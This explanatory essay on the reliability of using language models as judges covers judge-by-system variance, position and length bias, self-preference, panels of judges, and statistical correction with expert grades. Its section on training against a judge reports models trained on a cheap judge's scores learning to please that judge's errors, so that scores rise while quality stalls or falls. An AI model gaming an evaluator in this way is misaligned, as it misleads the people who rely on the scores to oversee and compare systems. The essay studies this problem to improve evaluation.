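The variance is multiplied by 2 because both systems' scores contain error. Suppose the system-by-judge variance is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, so that a judge typically favours or penalises a system by about 0.14 points. Even with unlimited tasks, the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.02), or 0.39 points. Using three judges reduces the variance to 0.0067 and the minimum detectable difference to 0.23 points.

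The name is slightly misleading, because a true gap of exactly that size would be detected only half the time. The measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 0.56 points with one judge or 0.32 with three.

Whether the interaction counts as error depends on the claim. If a company claims only that GPT-5 gives System A higher scores than System B, then how GPT-5 scores reports is part of what the company is measuring, and running enough tasks will show whether the claim is true. But claiming that A writes better reports implies that other competent judges would agree, so the interaction is error. Most leaderboard readers probably assume the broader claim.

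Using a model as a judge also means choosing a prompt and settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the same method to prompts, temperatures and ways of scoring, and includes the interaction between prompt and judge. Using the same judge model for every system doesn't remove these sources of error if the claim is meant to hold for other reasonable prompts too.

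If all the residual variation on ResearcherBench is treated as interaction between judges and systems, that interaction has a standard deviation of about 4 points out of 100, and the minimum detectable difference with one judge is about 11 points. Three systems and two judges are far too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2 to 26 points.

### How large the interaction is on chat benchmarks

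*Ask Which, Not How Good* provides a much larger dataset, although its tasks are general requests, not research. It has about 350,000 judgments, mostly of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each). Nine judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The tasks come from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard (500 prompts from real users), AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and a new set of prompts selected for producing large differences between systems.

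The study's measure of reliability is the share of variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between the systems. With one judge and unlimited tasks, it reaches a ceiling:

ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For MT-Bench with all nine judges, the system variance is 0.044 and the interaction is about 0.029, so the ceiling is 0.60. Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge that ran through a different provider. The author therefore treats the results for the six current judges as the main ones. This table also shows how many judges it would take to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional target, with 30 tasks and three runs:

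| Tasks | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| New set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With all nine judges, every estimated ceiling is below the target of 0.8. With only the six current judges, MT-Bench is the only benchmark with an estimated ceiling below 0.8, and its interval (0.68 to 0.87) includes the target. A single current judge can therefore be reliable on some benchmarks. Because the ceilings depend on which judges are included, a reliability coefficient means little unless researchers say which judges it covers.

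The effect of the choice of judge also depends on the systems being compared. Real differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the score variance on MT-Bench, but only 2.8% among ten current frontier models. A single judge would put two adjacent systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, barely better than chance.

The published variances for MT-Bench with nine judges imply roughly these minimum detectable differences on the 0–5 scale, with one run per judge:

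| Design | Scores per system | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one judge | 30 | 0.63 |
| 90 tasks, one judge | 90 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited tasks, one judge | – | 0.47 |
| 30 tasks, three judges | 90 | 0.43 |

Three judges on 30 tasks can detect a smaller gap than one judge on any number of tasks. The usual bootstrap resamples only the tasks, so it leaves out the error from the choice of judge. In this study, that made the margins of error too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

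Human raters also favour particular systems. On a set of news summaries graded by both people and models, the variance from this favouritism was 0.34 times the variance from real differences between systems when experts graded, 0.67 times when crowd workers did, and 0.07 to 0.13 times when models did. Replacing a model judge with a single human expert could therefore make a ranking less reproducible, even if the expert's individual scores were more accurate.

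### A better grading procedure

All of these ceilings come from one generic prompt that asked for an overall score from 0 to 5. The author also graded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and gives the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, tasks and judges, the share of variance due to real differences rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

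The number of calls to the judge stayed the same, so this improvement cost far less than a larger panel. But the prompt, the range and the reference answers all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The reference answers are the most likely reason, given how much official answers helped the judges in Lin's exam study. If so, the gain would be smaller for research tasks that have no reference answer.

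The same comparison shows why adding more tasks can be wasteful. To reach a reliability of 0.75 with MT-Bench's own prompt, a benchmark needs either two judges and 30 tasks or one judge and 77 tasks. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of tasks, because the ceiling is 0.798. Estimates of the number of tasks needed are also very unstable near a ceiling. Before the author matched the two sets of data, the estimated ceiling was 0.804, and the estimate for reaching 0.80 with one judge was 860 tasks.

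### Preferences and position bias

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 normally ask the judge which of two answers is better. To test this approach, the author compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks. Four judges compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. With preferences instead of scores, the ceiling was 0.986 after averaging over the two orders, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Leaving out the oldest models lowered the ceiling to between 0.954 and 0.974. The final analysis has only 11 systems, but even 0.934, the lower end of the interval, is above every ceiling for the generic prompt with all nine judges.

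One judge may miss small gaps between systems even when the ceiling is high. The 11 systems were easy to rank because their win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. But the system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so with one judge and unlimited tasks, the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √0.0022, or 9.2 percentage points. The author reports 10.1 points for 500 tasks and 9.8 for 805, and attributes this to the limited number of tasks. By these figures, however, most of the error with that many tasks comes from the judge, and adding a second judge would help more than adding hundreds of tasks.

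Preferences also add position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, or about 54% against 46% for a system that wins half its comparisons overall. The size of the bias varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Putting every system in the same position therefore does not fully remove the bias, because some systems gain more from that position than others do.

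*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared weaker and stronger judges on four datasets and found that the stronger ones had less position bias but still had some. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gave recent judges each pair of answers in both orders. The verdict changed when the order was swapped in 11% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for GPT-6 Luna, though some of those verdicts would have changed on a rerun in the same order.

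The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, or to count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls, which matters more for 7,500-word reports than for chat replies. None of these studies measured position bias on long research reports.

### Published improvements

*Ask Which, Not How Good* also examines whether published improvements are large enough to detect. A model read a random sample from a pool of 628 papers dated 2024 to 2026, and 227 papers in the sample compared systems using a model judge. Those 227 papers yielded 60 score improvements that could be converted to a 0–5 scale and 53 win-rate improvements.

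The median of the 60 improvements in scores was 0.28 points. With 30 tasks, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable differences on the four sets of tasks ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points. The comparison is most direct for MT-Bench, which accounts for 17 of the improvements. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below the minimum detectable difference, which is still 0.54 with MT-Bench's full 80 tasks. The median of the 53 improvements in win rates was 7 percentage points, and 37 of them were too small to detect with one judge, even if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and there are as many tasks as in the standard benchmarks.

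Between 60% and 73% of the 60 scores fall below the minimum detectable difference, depending on which benchmark sets the standard. The author offers these figures only as an upper limit. Most of the scores come from papers that used their own tasks and prompts, whose error nobody has measured. Many of these papers used more than 30 tasks, which would make smaller differences detectable, as would a better prompt than the generic one.

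These minimum detectable differences may be too high for two reasons. First, they come from all nine judges, including the weak and outdated ones. For the six current judges, MT-Bench's ceiling of 0.798 implies a minimum of about 0.29 points with unlimited tasks, assuming real differences between systems have the same variance as for all nine. This is much lower than 0.47 but still above the median MT-Bench improvement. Second, the study measured the interaction across models from different companies, while many papers compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself. A judge that scores one version's style highly will probably do the same for the other, so the interaction may be smaller. An improvement below the minimum can still be real, but the benchmark results alone don't establish it.

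Readers often can't make this check themselves. Of the 227 papers, 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of tasks, but only 46% reported any uncertainty, 39% specified the judge's version, and 20% said whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers found that 17% of them reported this last detail, close to the model's 20% for the same 30.

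### Rerunning the same judge

Rerunning the same judge measures only the noise between runs, not the judge's preferences for particular systems. Ayyagari studied this noise on three general chat benchmarks, with answers from ten models. Four judges each regraded the same answers ten times at temperature zero, which should make a model choose the same output every time.

On Arena-Hard, two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. The verdict changed at least once for 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. On the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7%.

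Changes like these mostly average out. If two runs disagree on 4.9% of verdicts, the variance from rerunning is about half of that, or 0.025 per verdict. Over 500 tasks, this gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points in a model's win rate, while the choice of tasks can contribute up to 2.2 points. So with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same on all ten runs, despite thousands of inconsistent verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed between runs in at least half of all pairs.

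Rerun noise also has little effect on how many neighbouring pairs in the main judge's rankings are statistically indistinguishable. The counts were six of nine pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2. A perfectly consistent judge would have produced the same counts, since they did not change when Ayyagari removed the rerun noise and kept the uncertainty from sampling tasks. With the tasks fixed and only the rerun noise left, they fell to three and two.

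Different judges disagreed with each other much more than reruns of the main judge did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 13. Ayyagari also listed 15 comparisons with an expected winner, such as a newer model against an older one from the same company. The expected winner won in all ten Gemini runs for 12 of these comparisons, but in every run of every available judge for only 8.

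Some of this disagreement may have come from the setup. A length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval 2, where few answers were cut off. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had very little room to reason before its verdicts, which may have raised or lowered its consistency.

Researchers who measure rerun noise also need to make sure that the judge runs again, because some services store a response and return it when they receive an identical request. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that 99.8% of its repeated judgments were at first stored responses, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari did not block stored responses, so the true rates of change may be higher than the published ones.

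### Panels of judges

Averaging scores across a panel divides the system-by-judge variance by the number of judges, provided that the judges' biases are independent. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports biases that a panel can average out. Five models answered MT-Bench questions and graded themselves and each other from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash, but the other four judges scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own grading and came last in every other judge's.

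Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score to the choice of judge. That figure applies to a single model's score and includes differences in how strict the judges are in general. When the same judges grade every system, those differences cancel out, and the choice of judge has a much smaller effect on the gaps between systems' scores.

A panel doesn't have to cost more than a single judge. Zhu and colleagues have the judges take turns, so that one grades the first task, another the second, and so on. Each judge has the same influence on the average, but the benchmark pays for only one score per answer. In simulations with five scores per task, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of cases. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and to 20% when they took turns on five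 different answers, because the extra answers also reduced the effect of random variation in what the model wrote.

With the MT-Bench variances above, splitting 30 tasks among three judges would lower the minimum detectable difference from 0.63 to about 0.50 for the same number of scores. Splitting 90 tasks among them would lower it to about 0.36, compared with 0.43 if all three graded the same 30 tasks. However, the same judge must grade every system's answer to a given task. Otherwise, one system may get a strict judge on a task where another gets a lenient one.

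For research benchmarks, new tasks and reports can cost far more than extra grading, so it may make sense for every judge to grade every report. The second judge can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $112 to grade the three ResearcherBench systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another $18 to grade them with Gemini 3 Flash. Running the same judge again is usually a poor use of the money. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that the best way to allocate 120 scores per system on MT-Bench was 30 tasks, four judges and one run each, and that a single run was best at every budget it examined.

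The judges also need to differ enough from one another. In the same study, five open-weight judges disagreed about 2.2 times as much across model families as within them, and using one model through two providers added almost no independence. Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples also added little when their errors were correlated.

Using a variety of judges doesn't make up for a bad one. Rao and Callison-Burch combined the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B by majority vote on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The panel matched 57.1% of the reference labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone and only 19.4% for Llama alone.

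Han and Kim found a similar problem on 4,000 pairs of chat responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with the ranking from the users' votes. The two judges that agreed most with the users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently. GPT-6 Luna differed on 15 pairs, and a majority vote of all five judges differed on 4. The votes measure users' preferences, so these figures don't prove that one judge was more accurate than another.

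Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. The users' votes significantly favoured one system in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite picked the users' favourite in the same 22 pairs and were both wrong about the other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right about seven. Accepting only the conclusions that Haiku and Luna shared removed most of Luna's errors, but left a result for only eight of the 23 pairs. A team without human votes would not know which of these cases applied to its judges.

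### When one judge is enough

Lin found that panels of two to six judges were equally reliable on exam questions, and concluded that one judge is enough when it has an official answer. This differs from the chat studies partly because the studies measure different things. Lin's reliability figure measures how well judges tell individual answers apart, while a ranking has to separate the averages of systems that often succeed and fail on the same tasks. A judge can tell answers apart well and still favour one system by enough to change a close ranking.

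Even so, the judges in Lin's study barely favoured particular systems. Claude Sonnet 5's answers led GPT-5.6 Luna's by 1.2 points out of 100 when Luna judged and by 0.3 when Sonnet judged, a change of 0.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 11.2 points on ResearcherBench. Lin's judges came from only two model families, but the official answers probably explain much of the difference, because they left judges little room to apply their own preferences.

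Judges can disagree even when they share a detailed rubric. ResearcherBench has about 14 criteria per question, written by people with training in AI research, and its two judges still disagreed on more than a fifth of the verdicts. Using a single judge is easier to justify for a scientific sub-problem with a known solution than for a literature report or a critique. For reports and critiques, designers can have several judges grade a sample of answers from closely matched systems, then estimate the system-by-judge variance to decide how many judges the full benchmark needs.

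## Whether a higher score means a better answer

A score gap between two systems can persist across new tasks, repeated runs and different judges without showing that the higher-scoring system does better research. For example, if every judge favors long reports, adding tasks and judges makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Detecting such a bias requires outside evidence, such as answers of known quality or grades from experts.

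### Longer reports

On ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents, and lower for Perplexity's, whose reports were the shortest. A correlation of 0.26 means length accounts for about 7% of the variance in scores. These figures compare reports on different tasks, so part of the correlation may arise because some tasks call for longer reports and are also easier.

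Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for why longer reports score higher. Longer reports may cover more of what the criteria ask for, or judges may prefer long reports even on narrow criteria. Even if the first explanation is right, the longer report isn't necessarily better. A report that lists forty side effects of a drug will probably include the three in the rubric, but a doctor might get more use from a report that names only those three. Some rubrics therefore subtract points for verbosity.

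Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then grade one another's answers. When the same judge graded answers to the same question, answers twice as long scored an average of 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. The longer answers may have deserved some of that gain. But useful content can't explain the result of an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which judges still gave long medical answers high scores after the experimenters had matched them with unrelated questions.

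In Lin's exam study, longer answers to the same question also scored higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, but such a correlation can exist without judges rewarding length itself. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet earned almost the same average score, 87.5% against 86.8%. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, not length. This is plausible, but Sonnet's answers could also have been weaker and gained points for their length, and no human graded them.

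Some researchers adjust scores for length with a regression. Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NoeVera*, did this when they tested an AI assistant for research on running language models efficiently. Two judges from different model families graded each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third grader settled large disagreements. For each system, the researchers then estimated how much the score rose with the logarithm of length, while giving each task its own baseline. They used this slope to estimate the average score the system would have had with answers of 1,240 words:

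adjusted average = average score − slope × (average log length − log 1,240)

When the regression uses the logarithm of length, every doubling of length changes the predicted score by the same amount. Suppose System A averages 70 points with reports of 2,480 words, System B averages 68 with reports of 1,240 words, and each doubling adds 4 points. Adjusted to B's length, A's score is 66, so B now leads. This adjustment is right if A's extra words are padding, but it removes points that A earned if those words describe two important trials that B missed. Scores rise with length in both cases, so the regression can't distinguish them.

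In the NoeVera study, adjusting for length moved scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed no ranking. The adjustment would matter more for an agent whose reports average 7,500 words. If scores rose by 4 points with each doubling of length, the adjustment would lower that agent's score by about 10 points, based on a guess about how it would score on short reports, which it may never have written.

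Designers can avoid much of the problem by setting a length in the task, as Ye and Benton did when they asked for research plans of about 1,000 words. They can also test the judge by having an editor shorten some reports without removing content and then regrading them. If the scores fall, the judge is rewarding length.

### Judges grading their own models' answers

Ansari and colleagues also measured self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour answers from its own model. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers to a question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias compares two opinions of the same answer:

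rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Using a rubric made little difference to this bias, which was 1.26 places when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without one. The rubric covered five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, so specific criteria for each question might have reduced the bias more. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce it either. On 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, which suggests that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to the name.

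The size of the bias is hard to compare between models because a judge has little room to raise answers that already rank near the top. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places could hardly have been larger. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Raw scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did on the 0–5 scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it gives everyone low scores. A fair test therefore has to subtract each judge's general strictness first.

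A model could also be right about its own answer when the other seven judges are wrong, and the physicians' review that might settle this is incomplete. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using criteria that a computer can check. In one experiment, judges predicted whether a program would pass a particular test, and running the program showed whether they were right. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, so a ratio that large can come from fairly few mistakes. On a test of following instructions, such as avoiding commas, most of the twelve judges showed no clear self-preference.

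Pombal and colleagues then measured the effect on scores using HealthBench, the set of health conversations with physicians' rubrics. They used a majority vote of five judges as the reference and corrected for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high, and Llama 4 Maverick scored itself 0.2 points too low.

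A judge's overrating of itself affects a ranking only to the extent that it overrates itself more than its rivals. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0, so it inflated its own lead over Sonnet by 2.6 points. That is twice the gap between the top two agents on ResearchRubrics. Sonnet overrated GPT-5 by 1.9 points and itself by 1.5.

Lin found no self-preference, and each of the two models scored the other's answers slightly higher than its own. This may be because most of Lin's questions had an official answer. A judge has less room to favor its own work when it is given the correct answer than when it has to work out whether a program passes a test. But the study had only one model per family, 24 questions and no human grades, so it could easily have missed a modest bias. Research reports rarely have an official answer, so the two studies that found self-preference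 are probably the better guide for them, although neither used research tasks.

Designers can exclude a judge from grading its own company's system to avoid self-preference, but this can create a new bias. If three judges give every system 60, 70 and 80 points, excluding the strictest one only for its own company's system raises that system's average from 70 to 75. Designers therefore need to put the judges' scores on a common scale first. Using judges from several companies also helps. A majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference in the instruction-following test but did not eliminate it.

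### Fatal flaws

A rubric can't reward a good idea that its writers didn't foresee, and it can also give too many points to an answer with one fatal flaw. The critiques in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues illustrate the second problem, because the experts rated separate qualities and also gave an overall rating. The first two critiques below address the attempt to derive a moral duty from Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the third addresses an argument for approval voting. The first column of figures is a simple average of the main rater's scores for centrality, strength, correctness, clarity and freedom from dead weight:

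| Critique | Average of five qualities | Centrality × strength | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the first premise contains an "ought" | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Says the second premise is itself a moral claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Says approval voting still rewards strategy | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The first critique is clear, concise and addresses the argument's central point, but it is wrong. Averaging its scores still gives it 60%, even though it fails at what matters most. In these three cases, multiplying centrality by strength gives scores much closer to the overall ratings.

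When scores are multiplied, one grading mistake can decide the whole result. Claude Opus 4's mistaken strength rating of 0.9 for the first critique would raise the product of the five qualities from 0 to 0.9, but their average by only 0.18. In a report rubric with dozens of criteria, it is safer to multiply the scores for only a few requirements, and to have a second judge or a person check any verdict that would make the report fail by itself.

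Rubric writers can also reward the wrong behaviour. When Guha Neogi and colleagues audited their rubrics, they removed six items that gave credit for using a tool even if the system used the evidence incorrectly.

Experts could test a whole rubric by choosing the better report in each of several pairs, without seeing the criteria or the scores. If they often preferred the lower-scoring report, their reasons would show what the rubric had missed. A stricter test would compare scores with later results, for example by carrying out a sample of experiment plans to see which produce useful findings. High scores don't guarantee success in practice. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a study in which models' scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with their clinical performance.

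The NoeVera researchers were able to check outcomes for one kind of recommendation, the settings for servers that run language models. They used a simulator to predict how much work the servers would handle with each group of settings, then measured it on real hardware. The predicted and measured rankings were similar, with a median correlation of 0.83. But the simulator predicted that the default settings would handle 8.7% less work than the best ones, while the measured difference was 25%. A rubric could likewise rank plans correctly without its scores showing how much better one plan is than another.

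### Training against a judge

Training a model on a judge's scores makes it more likely to write whatever that judge rates highly, including things that the judge rates highly by mistake. The score can then keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

Ye and Benton studied this with plans for AI alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a short research proposal and had to plan the best first experiment, in enough detail that someone could carry it out in about a week without making further decisions. The researchers used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from two programmes that train alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert and graded plans from 0 to 100. Haiku was the cheap judge and used the same grading prompt.

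Training directly on Opus's scores raised them by 18 points. When Ye and Benton trained on Haiku's scores instead, Opus's scores rose by about 7 points (39% as much) and then began to fall. They knew when to stop only because they had Opus grade new plans every 50 to 100 training steps, since Haiku's scores alone would have given them no reason to stop there.

A rubric didn't solve the problem. Ye and Benton had Opus write grading instructions for Haiku, based on ten plans that both models had graded, and repeated this as training went on. The best result was about 35% of the possible gain, no better than with the original prompt. In a second experiment, where the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, a similar rubric raised the gain from 8% to 35% of a possible 39 points. Rewriting the rubric later added little, because Qwen was by then giving nearly all the stories top marks.

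Training the cheap judge on thousands of Opus's full written assessments, and updating it as the plans changed, recovered all 18 points with about a tenth as many expert gradings. In the story experiment, a judge trained only on Opus's numerical scores did much worse, and story quality began to fall within 200 steps of each update.

Ye and Benton also worked out when training on one judge should please another. As a first approximation, for a small amount of training:

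change in expert's average ∝ average of (expert's score × cheap judge's score)

Both scores are measured relative to their averages for the same prompt, so if the two judges' scores are positively correlated, the expert's average should rise. In practice, it sometimes fell when the formula predicted a rise. The researchers suggest this is partly because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long. The correlation between the judges also weakened during training. A judge that agreed with experts when a benchmark came out may therefore agree with them much less on answers from systems that developers have since trained on its scores.

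No person graded the plans, so the study doesn't show how many of the 18 points a human researcher would have seen as an improvement. Long training on Opus's scores also made the outputs too similar, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop. They ran each method only once or twice.

Developers can exploit a judge's errors by training on its scores, and using those scores to choose between versions of a system has a similar effect. Suppose half the variance in the versions' scores comes from real differences in quality and half from the judge's errors. If both follow a bell-shaped curve, a version that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. Running the same judge on new tasks won't reveal the overestimate if the judge consistently prefers that version's style.

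Sharma and colleagues released all the prompts and rubrics for ResearchRubrics, which lets others check the grading but also lets developers train on them. To guard against this, benchmark designers can keep some tasks and criteria private and use a final judge that developers have not trained on. If a system's score rises on the public tasks but not on the private ones, the increase probably comes from training on the public tasks.

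### Correcting a judge with expert grades

Experts rarely have time to grade every report, but they can grade a random sample and use it to correct the judge's average. The standard method is:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives 500 reports an average score of 72. Experts grade a random 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores, and their scores average 6 points lower than the judge's on the same 50. Subtracting 6 from 72 gives a corrected average of 66.

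The correction removes the judge's average error but adds uncertainty, because it relies on only 50 comparisons. The variance of the result is:

variance = variance of experts' scores / all answers + variance of the differences × (1 / sample − 1 / all answers)

If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the differences between expert and judge scores have a standard deviation of 16, the variance of the estimate is 400/500 + 256 × (1/50 − 1/500), or 5.4. The standard error is then 2.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 4.6 points either way. The judge's own average would have a margin of only 1.8 points if its scores were as spread out as the experts', but it would be centred on the wrong number. The 50 expert grades alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so adding the judge's grades improves the estimate about as much as 24 more expert grades would.

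Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible weighting of them, the share of expert labels saved is the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 20 right ones, which gives a squared correlation of 0.375 and saves 37.5% of the labels. If it instead accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones, it saves only 14%. As the system improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so the judge's own mistakes more easily outnumber them.

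On a continuous scale, the same rule makes the reduction in expert grades depend on how well the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. Halving the number of expert grades requires a correlation of about 0.71 on individual answers. A judge that is only good at ranking systems may have a much lower correlation.

When two systems have close scores, each needs its own correction, because the judge may overrate one more than the other. The formula can also correct the gap between their scores directly. Suppose experts regraded both leading agents' reports on 30 of the 101 tasks in ResearchRubrics. If the experts' gap had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, and the difference between the judge's gap and the experts' gap had a standard deviation of 12, the corrected gap would have a standard error of 2.4 points. That could reveal a large bias towards one agent, but it is too imprecise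 to confirm a lead of 1.3 points.

A small sample of human grades is more useful when the gap between systems is large. In the NoeVera study, two systems researchers graded 36 answers, 18 each from NoeVera and a rival agent. Guha Neogi and colleagues used these grades only to check how well the model judges agreed with people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges agreed with the people almost as closely (0.77) as the people agreed with each other (0.79). The team could also have used the grades to correct the judges' scores. If the differences between judge and human grades had a standard deviation of 0.16, the correction to the gap would have a margin of error of about 0.11. NoeVera's lead was 0.18, so it would remain after the correction unless the judges had overrated NoeVera by considerably more than its rival.

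The corrected average is only as good as the experts' grades. If the experts share a preference for long reports, the correction will preserve it. Grading a small sample carefully, with time for the experts to discuss their disagreements, may therefore be more useful than grading a larger one quickly.

### The smallest difference that matters

A statistically significant gap between two systems can still be too small to matter. If their score differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference over 10,000 tasks has a standard error of 0.15 points, so a gap of half a point would be highly significant.

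A lead in points is easier to interpret when it is translated into a difference a reader would notice. If a rubric's positive weights total 80, an essential requirement with a weight of 4 is worth 5 points on a 100-point scale. A lead of 1.3 points could then mean that one system meets one more essential requirement in about a quarter of its reports. That matters more if the requirement is a warning about a drug than if it is a definition most readers already know.

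Designers can set a threshold for a meaningful score difference by showing experts pairs of reports on the same task, without the scores, and asking which they would rather use. Suppose the experts prefer the higher-scoring report 53% of the time when the scores are less than 5 points apart, 62% of the time for gaps of 5 to 10 points, and 80% of the time for larger gaps. Designers might then treat 10 points as a difference that matters in a single report. They can also time how long experts take to correct each report until it is fit to use. If each additional point saves two minutes, and a team thinks saving ten minutes per report would justify changing systems, its threshold is 5 points.

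A threshold for single reports can't be applied directly to averages. An average gap of 2 points could mean that every report is 2 points better, which nobody would notice, or that one report in ten is 20 points better and the rest are the same. Designers can also publish how often each system's report beats the other's by more than the threshold. They should choose the threshold before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that their preferred system just exceeds.

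A threshold for the smallest average gap that matters makes a confidence interval easier to interpret. For the top two agents on ResearchRubrics, the interval runs from −1.6 to +4.2 points if the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. If experts decided that only an average gap of at least 5 points matters, that interval would rule out an important difference in either direction. A threshold of 2 points would leave the question open. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in tasks and runs, so a judge that overrated one agent by a few points could still hide a larger difference or create a false one.
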